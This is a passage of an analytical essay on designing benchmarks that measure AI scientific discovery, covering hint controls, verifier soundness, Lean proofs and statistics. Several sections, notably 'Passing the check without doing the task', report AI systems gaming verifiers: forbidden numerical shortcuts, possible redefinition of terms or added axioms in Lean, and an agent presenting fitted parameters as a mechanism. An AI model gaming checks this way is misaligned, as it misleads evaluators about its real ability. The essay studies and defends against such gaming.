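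Several people have trained models that could take such a test. *GPT-1905* has 3.29 billion parameters and was trained on about 40 billion tokens of English books and newspapers published before 1905. A related model, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, is a step towards a version trained specifically for discovery. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes another model trained on historical text. A larger model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931.

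A failure by one of these models would be weak evidence about AI in general. GPT-1905, for example, had less than 0.3% as much training text as models that learned from 15 trillion tokens. Talkie's developers also trained a modern model with the same design and amount of computing, according to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* page. If both Talkie and the modern model fail a task, the task may be too hard for models of that size.

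In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) tried a much smaller version of the test. They looked at whether language models about the size of GPT-2, a 2019 model, could discover the number zero. None did without examples. The models improved substantially after training on tens or hundreds of examples, and those that had first learned language needed about half as many. Keeping zero out of arithmetic exercises should be easier than keeping relativity out of a large collection of texts, so small tests like this one may be more reliable, though much less impressive.

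### Leaks of later knowledge

Text from after the cutoff dates has leaked into the historical models. Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026) reports that talkie, when asked about the US president of 1936 and his laws, named Roosevelt and listed three New Deal acts passed between 1933 and 1936. The standard version of GPT-1900 was also trained on some text from after 1900, and its developer made a separate version without it.

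Even a tiny leak of later text into the training data could spoil a test. If one in a million of talkie's training tokens were leaked, that would be 260,000 tokens, or about two books. An old physics text filed under its original date could have a modern introduction that contains the answer. *Introducing talkie* describes a check that measures how improbable nearly 5,000 historical events are under the model, grouped by decade. Such a check could reveal a large leak, but an average over thousands of events would hardly change if the model had been trained on one page about relativity.

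Later training can also introduce modern knowledge. Talkie's developers trained its conversational version on examples from old etiquette manuals, encyclopedias and similar books, but then used a language model as a judge to improve its answers. If the judge was a modern model, it may have rewarded modern ideas.

The question can leak the answer too, because whoever writes it knows which observations turned out to matter. A designer who asks what would follow if every observer measured the same speed of light has supplied Einstein's most surprising assumption. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) argues that AI is rapidly getting better at deduction but has no mechanism for the intuitive jump from experience to new axioms. Whether or not this is right, a question that contains the axioms can test only deduction from them.

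It is more practical to test a strong current model on a discovery made after its training data ended, as Fluri and colleagues did with a cryptographic weakness. This avoids training a new model from scratch, and the model is capable enough for a failure to be informative. But few suitable discoveries are made between one model's cut-off and the next, and a model with web access could look them up.

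### Testing whether the hint matters

A system that succeeds after a hint might have succeeded without it, or any extra text might have helped by making its ideas more varied. To find out whether the system used the hint, evaluators can run the same task with the true hint, with a shuffled hint and with no hint. A shuffled hint is the true hint for another task in the benchmark, ideally one in the same field whose hint is similar in length and detail. The system could easily recognise a hint from a very different field as irrelevant.

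The success rates in this table are invented. The last column is for a null generator that gets the true hint and uses it mechanically.

| System | No hint | Shuffled hint | True hint | Null generator, true hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 30% | 1% |
| B | 10% | 28% | 30% | 1% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 90% | 85% |
| D | 30% | 30% | 30% | 1% |
| E | 10% | 2% | 30% | 1% |

System A benefits from the content of the hint. System B benefits almost as much from a wrong hint, so the right content adds little. System C's hint gives away most of the solution, and the designer should replace it. System D doesn't need the hint, perhaps because it is very capable or because it remembers the answer. System E uses good hints but also follows bad ones, which would be a serious weakness in research, where nobody knows in advance which clues are good. Comparing only the true and shuffled hints would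 exaggerate how much the true hint helps System E, so the benchmark also needs a condition with no hint.

The comparison needs a fair number of tasks. With 100 independent tasks per condition, a difference between 30% and 10% is about 3.6 times its standard error, which is convincing. With 20 tasks per condition, the same difference is only about 1.6 times its standard error and could be due to chance.

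Success should mean passing the verifier where there is one, because a shuffled hint could raise a score for originality without helping to solve the problem. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, random sources of inspiration made people's product ideas more original. Xu and colleagues varied the amount of information in the context but didn't report a condition with the wrong context, so their results can't separate the effect of an abstract but accurate description from the effect of a vague or irrelevant one.

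Yu and colleagues came closer to this control. Their system turns up to twenty papers into a network of problems, methods and results, with labels describing how they are related, and a model develops ideas from it. In one of ten conditions, the team shuffled only the labels. No difference in methodological novelty between conditions remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The experiment therefore provides no good evidence that correct labels made the ideas newer, but with only 40 topics and noisy model judges, it could have missed a small benefit. It also tested only part of the hint, because the papers themselves were still relevant.

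On the hardest open problems, this control may reveal nothing, because a system that never succeeds will score zero whichever hint it gets. Designers could first test their hints on easier problems of the same kind, or count partial progress if they can check it reliably.

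## Partial verifiability

A benchmark can only count success or partial progress that it can check. A verifier is sound if it never accepts a wrong answer, and complete if it never rejects a right one. Neither property is much use alone, since a program that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

On hard problems, where right answers are rare, an unsound verifier usually does more harm than an incomplete one. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 submissions are right. A sound verifier that misses three of them reports seven successes, all real, which slightly understates the systems' performance. A complete verifier that wrongly accepts 3% of the other 990 reports about 40 successes, three quarters of them false, which overstates performance fourfold.

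Very few research questions have a verifier that is both sound and complete. Others, such as what causes Alzheimer's disease, have no quick check, so a benchmark would have to rely on opinion. Most useful open-ended tasks lie in between and are partially verifiable, which means that someone can reliably check some necessary conditions of success, but not everything that makes an answer good. There are at least four kinds of partial check.

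| Check | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed object | A grid of numbers with a required property | Whether the method is new, and what to do if no such object exists |
| Strong numerical evidence | A formula that matches an integral to 20 digits | Whether the formula is exactly right |
| Necessary conditions | A theory of dark matter has to fit the rotation of galaxies | Whether the theory is true |
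| How a claim rests on its evidence | A claimed effect in a data set has to survive a comparison with controls | Whether the claim matters, and whether it holds elsewhere |

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, ranks verification signals. Formal verifiers are at the top, followed by executable tests and physical experiments. Human judgement, weak signals and a model's own opinion are at the bottom. Benchmark designers would prefer to use the signals near the top, but few questions can be checked with them.

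### Constructed objects

Every problem in *FrontierMath: Open Problems* comes with its own verifier. In the problem about the 668-by-668 grid, for example, there are 2^446,224 ways to fill the grid with 1s and −1s, too many to try. But an ordinary computer can check one grid in about a second by testing whether each of the 222,778 pairs of rows agrees in exactly half its places. This difference in computation between finding an answer and checking it is usually called the generator–verifier gap.

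This check accepts every valid grid and rejects every invalid one, but a system that proved that no such grid exists would have nothing to submit. Epoch AI estimates that 10–40% of the 50 problems, or 5 to 20, have no solution of the required kind, and nobody knows which. The estimate comes from adding up very rough guesses about each problem. Epoch AI left out problems that mathematicians agree have no solution, but kept some where opinion is divided, including one that amounts to disproving a famous conjecture about four-dimensional shapes.

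Some verifiers accept strong evidence instead of proof. For example, most experts believe that nobody can factor certain very large integers within a set time without a general mathematical breakthrough. A program can easily confirm that a system has factored several of them in time. This wouldn't prove that the system's method always works, but the result would be very hard to explain without such a breakthrough.

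Verifiers can also miss correct answers. On 31 July 2026, Epoch AI withdrew two problems because their verifiers wouldn't detect correct solutions reliably enough. One was about surfaces with many singular points, and the other was about a procedure for recognising knots that a single change can undo. The knot verifier could miss a correct procedure because a program can test it only on particular examples, which the procedure might be too slow to finish. Epoch AI later removed a third problem because it was no longer confident that any counterexample was small enough for the verifier to check.

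The knot problem was in the benchmark's highest tier of notability, so an unreliable verifier can lead to serious errors. Epoch AI sensibly tests its verifiers on variants of the problems with known solutions, but a new solution may take a different form from any of the known ones.

Requiring an object also limits which mathematics the benchmark covers. Epoch AI acknowledges that its problems favour constructions, mostly in combinatorics and number theory, and that AI may be especially good at problems of this kind. Most open problems require a proof of a general statement, and a designer can't restate those as a search for an object.

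### Matching digits

*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) introduces *HorizonMath*, a benchmark that relies more heavily on numerical evidence. Its current version has 113 problems (Adamczewski and Bloom report 101, probably from an earlier version). Ten already have solutions and serve as calibration. The others require an object that nobody has found, an improvement on a published record, or, most often, an exact formula for a number that mathematicians can only approximate.

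One problem gives a complicated integral, approximately equal to 1.77425, that arose in a calculation in physics. GPT-5.4 Pro proposed

Γ(1/4)² / (8√π) + Γ(3/4)² / √π,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The formula matches the integral to 140 digits. The benchmark requires a match to 20, or to as many digits as the team has verified if that is fewer.

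A formula that matches twenty digits is very unlikely to do so by coincidence. If a program tried a million unrelated formulas with values of about the right size, roughly ten would match the first five digits by chance, but the probability that any would match all twenty is about one in a hundred trillion. With only eight verified digits, the probability of a chance match would be about 1%, so the evidence is weaker for problems with fewer verified digits.

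But a system can match every digit without finding a formula, because it can compute the integral numerically, which is routine. A null generator that did this would pass most problems of this type. The rules therefore forbid numerical integration, hard-coded constants and similar shortcuts, and a language model checks each submitted program for them.

The table shows how much depends on this filter. Its last two columns follow from the team's counts.

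| Model | Accepted solutions | Matched the number but broke the rules | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol Max | 13 | 16 | 12% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 10 | 50 | 9% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 8 | 43 | 7% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 13 | 3% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 10 | 3% | 12% |

Without the filter, the scores would be far too high, and the best system would drop to third place. Wang and colleagues concede that the filter, which is a model judge, may accept subtle loopholes or reject unusual but legitimate answers. Its task is much easier than that of the novelty judges, though, because whether a program calls an integration routine has a definite answer.

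Six of the accepted solutions from GPT-5.6 Sol Max were for unsolved problems, and GPT-5.4 Pro had found three of them. Experts have since verified all six. The team recommends treating a passing formula as a strong conjecture until someone proves it.

### Proofs in Lean

A benchmark that asks for proofs in Lean doesn't need a separate verifier for every problem, because the same small kernel checks every proof. A system may prove either a conjecture or its negation, so a false conjecture is still a fair task.

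*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) used Lean to test models on 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a public catalogue of number patterns. Tsoukalas and colleagues had used Google's Gemini models to select the conjectures and translate them into Lean. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of them (30%) on a budget of $50 per conjecture. Tsoukalas and colleagues' elaborate, purpose-built search system had settled 44 at a similar cost.

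Claude Fable 5 settled 44% of a random subset of 100 conjectures, with $200 to spend on each. The success rate rose by about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending. Giving the models 476,000 mathematics papers to consult did not change their scores, so success probably didn't depend on finding the right paper.

This result is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the conjectures had probably received little attention. Gemini had instructions to avoid famous problems. A single prolific author proposed 37% of the conjectures, and for 47% of them the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no links or references.

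The 68 conjectures in *FrontierMath Erdős*, which Bloom chose for their difficulty and interest, gave very different results with the same kind of check.

| | OEIS Open, random subset | FrontierMath Erdős |
|---|---|---|
| Conjectures | 100 | 68 |
| Budget for each | $200 | $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 44% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | not tested | 3% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 also scored 0% on *FrontierMath Erdős*. Each had one attempt at each conjecture, with up to 72 hours to work and no internet access. Both could write and run programs, use Lean, and search an offline collection of papers from 2022 or earlier.

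Adamczewski and Bloom had to correct GPT-6 Astra's score because OpenAI hadn't yet published the model's prices when they ran the test. They had used GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half as high, so the attempts that reached the cost limit had actually cost $545–572. After recomputing the costs, they disallowed a third solution, which had cost $405. At this success rate, one solution costs about $10,000 on average.

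Two successes are too few to rank the systems. If they had fallen at random among the 340 attempts by all five systems, the same system would have had both about 20% of the time. The additional attempts are better evidence about Astra, which solved one of the two problems in all six of its attempts and the other in all four. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think these ten solutions contain six distinct arguments, three for each problem, so Astra wasn't just repeating one argument it had found by luck.

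By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems in Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark, according to its page. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release. The count includes solutions by anyone, at any cost and with any amount of help, so it isn't a score for any model. Later models may learn these solutions in training, which would affect their scores. Epoch AI's remedy is to compare models only on problems that were still unsolved when the models' training data ended. Excluding all 17 solved problems would leave 51.

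### What a formal proof leaves open

Lean's kernel is as close to a sound verifier as mathematics has, but it checks a proof only against the formal statement. Small details in translating a conjecture into Lean can change its meaning. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0, and a translator who forgets this may turn a deep conjecture into a trivial one.

Adamczewski found some evidence of defective formal statements by running a second proof checker on Claude Opus 4.8's solutions. The second checker rejected the solutions to five conjectures, whose formal statements had an unusual defect, and accepted solutions to two others that the first checker had run out of resources to verify. The score fell only from 147 to 144, but other mistranslations may remain, and they are likely to be easier to solve than the intended conjectures. In *FrontierMath Erdős*,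 50 of the formal statements came from a public library, and AI translated the other 18 for Bloom to review. Epoch AI was still looking for more expert reviewers when it announced the benchmark.

A Lean benchmark is also a very incomplete test of mathematical ability. A system may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, perhaps because it uses a theorem missing from Lean's library. OpenAI's solution to the unit distance problem took 18 pages in ordinary prose. A later Lean version had 1.2 million lines, mostly because one deep result wasn't in the library, as Epoch AI explains. A system with a $300 budget could have had the whole idea and still scored zero because it couldn't finish the Lean version.

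Mathematicians sometimes value an answer that Lean would reject as incomplete. If someone showed that an Erdős conjecture implies a much more famous open problem, many would accept that result as the final answer on the conjecture for now, but the benchmark's rules would give it no credit.

A valid proof also doesn't have to contain a new or important idea. One of GPT-6 Astra's additional solutions shows how much work can remain after a proof is checked. Problem 1 on the Erdős website, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of positive whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra proved that no fixed fraction works, however small.

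Bloom then had to figure out how the proof worked. He reinterpreted it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points, and found this more natural than the model's own approach. The proof doesn't show how large n has to be, but a little more work could probably remove that limitation. All of this is relevant to whether the idea is new and where it might lead, but doesn't affect whether Lean accepts the proof. First Proof's referees address part of the problem by grading exposition and attribution as well as correctness.

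A benchmark of conjectures also can't test whether a system asks good questions. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it.

### Claims that rest on data

Graders can check how well evidence supports an empirical claim, even though empirical science has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. *TruthInsightBench* (2026) consists of 40 tasks based on published studies in ten fields. An agent receives the data and a neutral research goal, without the study's conclusions, and reports whatever it finds. The designers first confirmed that each study's two main results could be derived from the data. Rediscovering those results earns at most 10 of the 100 points for a task.

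A model judge scores each claim on 29 items grouped into six properties. It gives credit only for analyses the agent carried out, not for those it only suggested. The last column shows the range of average scores for the four agent programs tested, all of which used the same language model.

| Property | What the judge looks for | Points | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditability | A traceable path from the data to the claim | 45 | 78–81% |
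| Robustness | The claim survives changes in the sample or method | 15 | 9–14% |
| Control testing | Baselines and rival explanations have been ruled out | 15 | 11–16% |
| Generalization | The claim holds on independent data | 10 | 0–0.4% |
| Novelty | The claim adds something to earlier literature | 10 | 83–87% |
| Falsifiability | The claim specifies a test that could overturn it | 5 | 29–33% |

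The agents did well on novelty and badly on most tests of whether their claims were right. Random divergence would produce the same pattern. With enough columns of data, a program can always find a correlation that nobody has reported, and document every step.

The overall score is less useful for telling the two apart. It is 0.6 times the quality of the best claim plus 0.2 times that of the second best, with up to 10 points for the number of claims of at least modest quality, up to 10 for matching the original study, and deductions for claims that the agent's own results contradict. Suppose a null generator reports four arbitrary correlations, perfectly documented and new, with no further tests. Each claim could earn 45 + 10 = 55 points, which would make the overall score

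0.6 × 55 + 0.2 × 55 + 10 = 54.

The four agents averaged between 58.4 and 60.3. A designer could require a minimum score for controls and robustness before a claim receives any points for novelty.

*TruthInsightBench* provides little evidence about the best current systems, because the agents used DeepSeek-V4-Flash with extended reasoning turned off. The judge was a single compressed model, and the designers left checking its consistency for later. The near-zero scores for generalization are partly due to the benchmark itself, since some tasks provide only one block of data and no independent data for testing a claim.

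Checks of this kind also depend on what a system's developers release. Ding and colleagues examined 24 AI research systems and found that 83% had published code, but only 38% had published the random seeds or records needed to reproduce a run. The same share reported any method for checking novelty. (Two people who classified the systems agreed less often about novelty than about released materials, so that last figure is rougher.)

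### Problems that scientists have partly solved

A designer can set stronger conditions for problems whose answers scientists already partly understand. For *EurekaBench*, Geng, Wu and colleagues (2026) worked with experts in six fields to choose 26 such problems. One concerns the Antarctic ice shelves, where ice deforms differently when squeezed than when stretched. The agent runs simulated experiments for up to four hours, then submits an explanation of the mechanism, a program that implements it, and a log of its experiments.

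The benchmark checks three things separately:

- Scientific constraints: the mechanism must not violate basic assumptions of the field.
- Predictive accuracy: the program has to predict measurements that the agent hasn't seen.
- Insight: two model judges ask whether the mechanism can answer specific questions, 306 in total across the problems, such as what determines how easily the ice flows.

A mechanism that violates any constraint gets zero in the combined score, however accurate it is.

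| | Predictive accuracy | Insight | Problems where a constraint failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 of 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 of 26 |
| Human scientists | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 of 26 |

The two agents predicted measurements about as well as the scientists' published mechanisms did, but their mechanisms explained much less. A benchmark that measured only predictions would have missed this difference. In one neuroscience task, an agent adjusted the strengths of connections between neurons until the output matched the target, then presented the adjusted strengths as the mechanism.

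The size of the gap is less certain because Geng and colleagues based many of the questions on what the scientists had already found, which favors the scientists' mechanisms. When the team showed Claude Fable 5.1 the questions in advance, the contribution of insight to its combined score rose by 32.5 percentage points on one problem and 15.8 on another. Some of the agents' low scores may therefore reflect a different focus rather than a lack of understanding. The team acknowledges that an agent gets no credit for discoveries the questions don't cover.

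The judges may also have been too generous. They could run further experiments with an agent's mechanism to see whether it answered a question. Without this option, they credited Claude Fable 5.1 with 22.7% of the insights, so nearly half of its score depended on the judges' own work. A fusion scientist rated one of the model's submissions the best of those they had reviewed, but considered it closer to a master's student's work than a researcher's.

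### Passing the check without doing the task

A verifier bug that wrong answers rarely trigger does little harm in ordinary use, but an AI system that searches for whatever the verifier accepts can find it. If one wrong answer in 10,000 exploits a flaw, a system that submits 10,000 varied wrong answers has a 63% chance of hitting it, even without any information about the flaw.

*FrontierMath Erdős* assumes that a system may try to cheat. An agent could alter its own copy of Lean's library, redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial, or add the conclusion as an axiom. The final check therefore runs on a clean installation that the agent can't reach. The checker, Comparator, receives only the text of the proof, compares every definition with a trusted copy, and allows only Lean's three standard axioms.

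These precautions protect the software, but they can't ensure that an answer that passes the check also does the task. The forbidden shortcuts in *HorizonMath* gave numerically correct answers, and the neuroscience agent's program ran without tampering. In both cases, the designers had to add a second condition to exclude an answer that met the first.

Models differ a lot in how often they take such shortcuts. Wang and colleagues counted 50 rule-breaking solutions from GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex but only four from Kimi K2.6. The GPT models also attempted more problems, which may explain part of the difference.

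Even a low rate of cheating matters on a hard benchmark. Suppose a system honestly solves 3% of the tasks and cheats on 4%, and half of its cheating gets past the verifier. Its score would be 5%, and two in five of its successes would be false. If it cheated on 50% of the tasks instead, its score would be about 28%, and about nine in ten of its successes would be false.

The records of a run can reveal cheating that is not visible in the final answer. NIST (2025) encourages evaluators to use analysis tools to search transcripts for cheating and to share what they find. When few attempts at a benchmark succeed, people have time to read the transcript of every successful one.

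Designers also have to decide whether to publish their verifiers. *HorizonMath* publishes its verifiers, which lets outsiders find mistakes in them but also lets developers train or tune systems against them. Epoch AI sells access to the verifiers for *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, and OpenAI was the only buyer when the benchmark launched. Buying access is legitimate, but a company that can run a verifier as often as it likes can make many more attempts than the four per problem that Epoch AI allows in its own tests.

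### Value that no existing check can see

All of these checks assume that the designer knows some signs of a good answer in advance. Cao and Yang (2026) argue in *Beyond Fixed Representations* that this assumption fails for the most important kind of innovation, the creation of new concepts. Concepts such as entropy, information and the gene let people ask new questions, rather than giving better answers to existing ones, and much of their value appeared only in the theories and technologies that followed.

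Cao and Yang distinguish this from slow verification. A new drug may need years of trials, but everyone knows what would count as success, whereas the standard for judging a new concept may not exist yet.

Their own definition of a useful concept shows the difficulty. Let L(f) be the length of the shortest solution to a task f that a system can find with its existing concepts and a fixed amount of searching. Let L′(f) be the length after it adds a concept π, which takes L(π) to define. The concept pays for itself if

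L(π) + sum of L′(f) < sum of L(f),

where both sums cover the same family of tasks. They also require that some tasks become solvable only after the system has the concept.

Suppose a concept takes 50 symbols to define and saves 5 symbols in each solution. If people know of six tasks that use it, it saves only 30 symbols, fewer than its definition takes, so it fails the first test. If they later discover twenty more, it saves 130 and passes. The first verdict was wrong because most of the tasks were unknown.

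This objection is right that no benchmark can measure the full value of a new concept when it appears. It is less convincing as an argument against partial checks, because many new concepts also help with old problems. In the sixteenth century, mathematicians had a formula for solving cubic equations that sometimes required the square root of a negative number, which seemed meaningless. For x³ = 15x + 4, the formula gives

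x = ∛(2 + √−121) + ∛(2 − √−121).

Rafael Bombelli worked out rules for calculating with square roots of negative numbers and used them to show that Cardano's formula gives x = 4 for the equation x³ = 15x + 4. Anyone could check the answer without accepting the new numbers, since 4³ and 15 × 4 + 4 are both 64. This check was enough to separate Bombelli's rules from arbitrary ones, though it couldn't have revealed that complex numbers would become essential to quantum mechanics.

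Other concepts would have failed a reasonable check. If the Earth moves around the Sun, as Copernicus proposed in 1543, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly over the year. Astronomers looked for this shift but didn't find it until the 1830s, because the stars are much further away than almost anyone had thought. A benchmark that required a visible shift would have rejected the right theory for almost three centuries.

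A designer can reduce this risk by limiting the conditions to results that existing instruments or proofs have firmly established. Cao and Yang suggest that AI systems should keep apparently useless concepts long enough for later uses to emerge. Benchmark organisers could likewise archive failed submissions and regrade them whenever new data or tasks become available.

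## How the criteria pull against each other

A change that helps with one of the four criteria often harms another. For example, a check strict enough to stop random divergence can also reject a theory like Copernicus's.

### Stakes against checkability

The most important questions in a field are often about general theories, which a program usually can't check. Epoch AI concedes that the problems in *FrontierMath: Open Problems* may not require a solver to build new theory. It also had to withdraw the fundamental question about knots.

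Lean can check general theorems, but Epoch AI didn't use it in this benchmark because some problems are hard to state in Lean, the work needed to formalize an unknown solution is unpredictable, and Lean may have obscure bugs that an AI system could exploit. Epoch AI now runs both kinds of benchmark, and because the two methods exclude different problems, together they cover more problems than either would alone.

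Solving important problems also costs more. Each conjecture that Claude Opus 4.8 solved in *OEIS Open* cost about $10, according to Adamczewski. Including failures, which could cost up to $50 each, the total was at most about $130 per solution. For the Erdős problems, which have the same kind of check but matter much more to mathematicians, GPT-6 Astra cost about $10,000 per solution.

A designer can sometimes keep an important problem that can't be verified directly by checking one of its consequences. Some of Epoch AI's problems ask for a construction that works for every positive integer, which no amount of testing can confirm. The verifier instead runs the system's algorithm on integers that have no known construction and are too large for a blind search to find one.

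### ALPS, an extreme case

The answers in *ALPS* are almost perfectly checkable, but hardly anyone needs them. Its tasks concern operations, written ◇, that combine any two elements of a set into one element. An equational law is an equation that must hold for all elements. For example, x ◇ y = y ◇ x is true of addition but not of subtraction. Given a law, the AI model has to determine whether any set with at least two elements has an operation that obeys it. (A set with one element obeys every law, because there is nothing for that element to differ from.)

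If a finite set with two or more elements obeyed a law, a computer could find it by trying larger and larger sets. The benchmark therefore uses only laws that no such set can obey. Each law either forces all elements to be equal, which the model must prove, or is obeyed by some infinite set, which the model must construct.

A program can rule out every finite set at once by using a property that infinite sets lack. If a rule maps a finite set to itself and sends different elements to different elements, it must reach every element. This can fail on an infinite set. For example, on the whole numbers starting at 0, the rule n → n + 1 sends different numbers to different numbers but never reaches 0. Each law in the benchmark implies that a certain rule built from ◇ sends different elements to different elements. An automated theorem prover then assumes that this rule also reaches every element,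 and derives that all elements are equal. Since the assumption is true on every finite set, only an infinite set could obey the law and have more than one element.

The generator makes new laws by taking a law that only infinite sets obey and replacing one variable, say y, with y ◇ z or z ◇ y. It produced 10,474 candidates, of which 7,483 passed the screening. The provers used for screening settled 3,342 of these and left 4,141 unsettled. Eight configurations of leading provers then settled 91 of those (2.2%) with a limit of 30 seconds each, and only 23 more with a limit of ten minutes.

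*ALPS* treats this as evidence that no known general procedure is enough, so a solution requires creativity. But the 2.2% figure exaggerates the difficulty, because the 4,141 laws were those that provers had already failed to settle. Provers settled about 46% of all 7,483 laws. The remaining 4,027 may still be good tests.

To prove that all elements are equal, a model writes a chain of expressions from a to b in which each step follows from the law, and a program converts the chain into a Lean proof. To construct an infinite set, the model submits a short list of equations that describe the operation. A prover checks that the equations are strong enough to imply the law but weak enough to allow two different elements.

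The experiment used three OpenAI models that are now old, with up to three submissions per law and feedback after each.

| Model | 63 easy laws | The same laws with hints | 25 hard laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The hints were intermediate equations that a prover had derived. The rise from six to nine could easily be chance, because o3 solved only one of the nine when it ran again under the same settings. On the hard laws, 23 of o3's 25 final constructions were too strong.

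All the easy laws force their elements to be equal, and a simple program that rewrites expressions from both ends until they meet solved all 63 in under five seconds. This program is a null generator for the task, and it beat every model, so success on the easy laws can't be evidence of innovation. Success on the hard laws might be, but the result was zero out of 25, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 11%. Some hard laws may also have no answer that the judge can accept, because the prover must finish its check and might run forever on some infinite structures.

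The endless supply of new laws prevents memorization, but it also lets a developer train a model on millions of laws of the same kind, and the model could learn a procedure that is useless elsewhere. The low stakes are difficult to fix without giving up this supply. The provers did settle a pair of laws that an earlier research project had left open. A designer could raise the stakes by using only laws that mathematicians have asked about, but those would soon run out.

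### Breadth against qualified graders

First Proof's second round had ten problems from ten areas of mathematics, and Abouzaid and colleagues needed several rounds of invitations to find three referees for each. The search would have been much harder if the problems had combined areas. Ten areas form 45 pairs, so a benchmark with one problem for each pair would need to fill 135 referee places with people who know both areas.

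Even specialists in one area often disagree. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turned the referees' reports into a test for automatic graders. It discarded one system's error-filled solutions and, of the 29 or 30 by the other three systems, kept only the 16 on which the referees agreed. Only three of those were correct. Sixteen solutions are a small basis for replacing referees with a model judge, and a judge that called every one of them flawed would be right 81% of the time.

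First Proof's third round reduced the burden on referees by changing the scoring. According to *From Solvers to Research*, a wrong proof could receive a negative score, while a blank answer or an acknowledged partial result received zero for correctness. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege, a system based on Claude Opus 5.5, declined to submit solutions to five of the ten problems and got three right.

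Penalties for wrong proofs save referees' time but can also suppress good ideas. Suppose a right proof gains a point and a wrong one loses a point. If a system estimates that its proof is 40% likely to be right, it would expect to lose 0.2 points by submitting it. For every ten such proofs it withholds, referees avoid six wrong ones but miss four right ones.

A machine check helps more, because referees then read only the work that passes. Where no such check exists, each referee can assess the part of the work that falls in one field, with someone assigned to question the assumptions that connect the parts.

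### A narrow start against room for surprise

A fixed hint may be too generous for one system and too vague for another. *Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) instead measures how much help each system needs to arrive at a particular idea. The system asks a series of multiple-choice questions and assigns a probability to each answer. A second model, which knows the idea, picks the answers. Each pick counts as −log₂ p bits of help, where p is the probability the system gave that answer.

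For example, a system might ask which field the target idea belongs to and give computer vision a probability of 30%. If that is the right answer, the penalty is about 1.7 bits. The penalty is larger when the system gave the right answer a lower probability. When the system finally proposes an idea, a model judge checks whether it matches the target's central object and mechanism.

If guiding the system to an idea takes K bits in total, its chance of producing the idea without help is at least 2^(−K), averaged over guided runs. The researchers tested five models on 87 recent deep-learning papers. Claude Fable 5.1 had the lowest median, 69.9 bits, compared with 102.4 for GLM 5.3. At 69.9 bits, the guaranteed chance of proposing that particular idea unaided is only about one in 10²¹. The model could still often have good ideas, because there may be a huge number of other good ones.

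A benchmark designer could use the same method to measure how much a hint helps. A hint that lowers the bit count from 70 to 60 makes the guaranteed minimum chance of success about a thousand times higher. But the method requires a known target, so a system that proposes a different and better idea fails. The designer can therefore control how narrow the starting point is, but can't use the method to give systems more scope for unexpected ideas.

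A task with a precise goal still leaves room for new ideas if the method is open, and *Universe of Thoughts* treats the precision of the goal and the openness of the method as separate properties. In one of its tasks, a model designs a policy for controlling traffic on a one-lane bridge, with a specific objective but few restrictions on the solution. Lee and colleagues do something similar for research papers by listing what an agent must keep fixed and what it may choose. However, an idea that shows the goal itself was badly chosen would still get no credit.

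### Difficulty against statistical resolution

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems in *FrontierMath Erdős*, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none. Suppose the two systems are equally good and the two successes fell at random among their 136 attempts. The probability that both would go to Astra is

(68 × 67) / (136 × 135) ≈ 25%.

This calculation is a one-sided Fisher test, which gives the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven. The table shows the same test for other results. The second and third rows are invented examples, and the last two compare systems from First Proof's third round.

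| Better system | Other system | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 68 | 0 of 68 | 25% |
| 5 of 68 | 0 of 68 | 3% |
| 10 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 1.3% |
| ProofCouncil, 9 of 10 | Siege, 3 of 10 | 1.0% |
| ProofCouncil, 9 of 10 | GPT-6 Astra, 7 of 10 | 29% |

Astra's two solutions are real whatever the test says. Only the claim that Astra is better than Sol at such problems is weak.

The third row is much stronger evidence than the first, with fewer problems, because more of them were within reach. (Both systems attempt the same problems, so a test that compares them problem by problem is usually a little more sensitive. For two successes against none, it also gives 25%.)

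Adding more problems of the same difficulty is expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 3% and 1%, at a 5% significance threshold, a benchmark would need roughly 600 problems. At $300 each, these would cost up to $180,000 per system. Bloom also found only 68 open Erdős problems that met the standard. *OEIS Open* has 492 problems and distinguishes between systems much better, but the importance of its problems is doubtful. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 30% of them and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%, a difference of nearly three standard errors.

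Combining results from several rounds of a benchmark works only if the rules stay the same. *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling First Proof's second and third rounds, because both the problems and the scoring changed.

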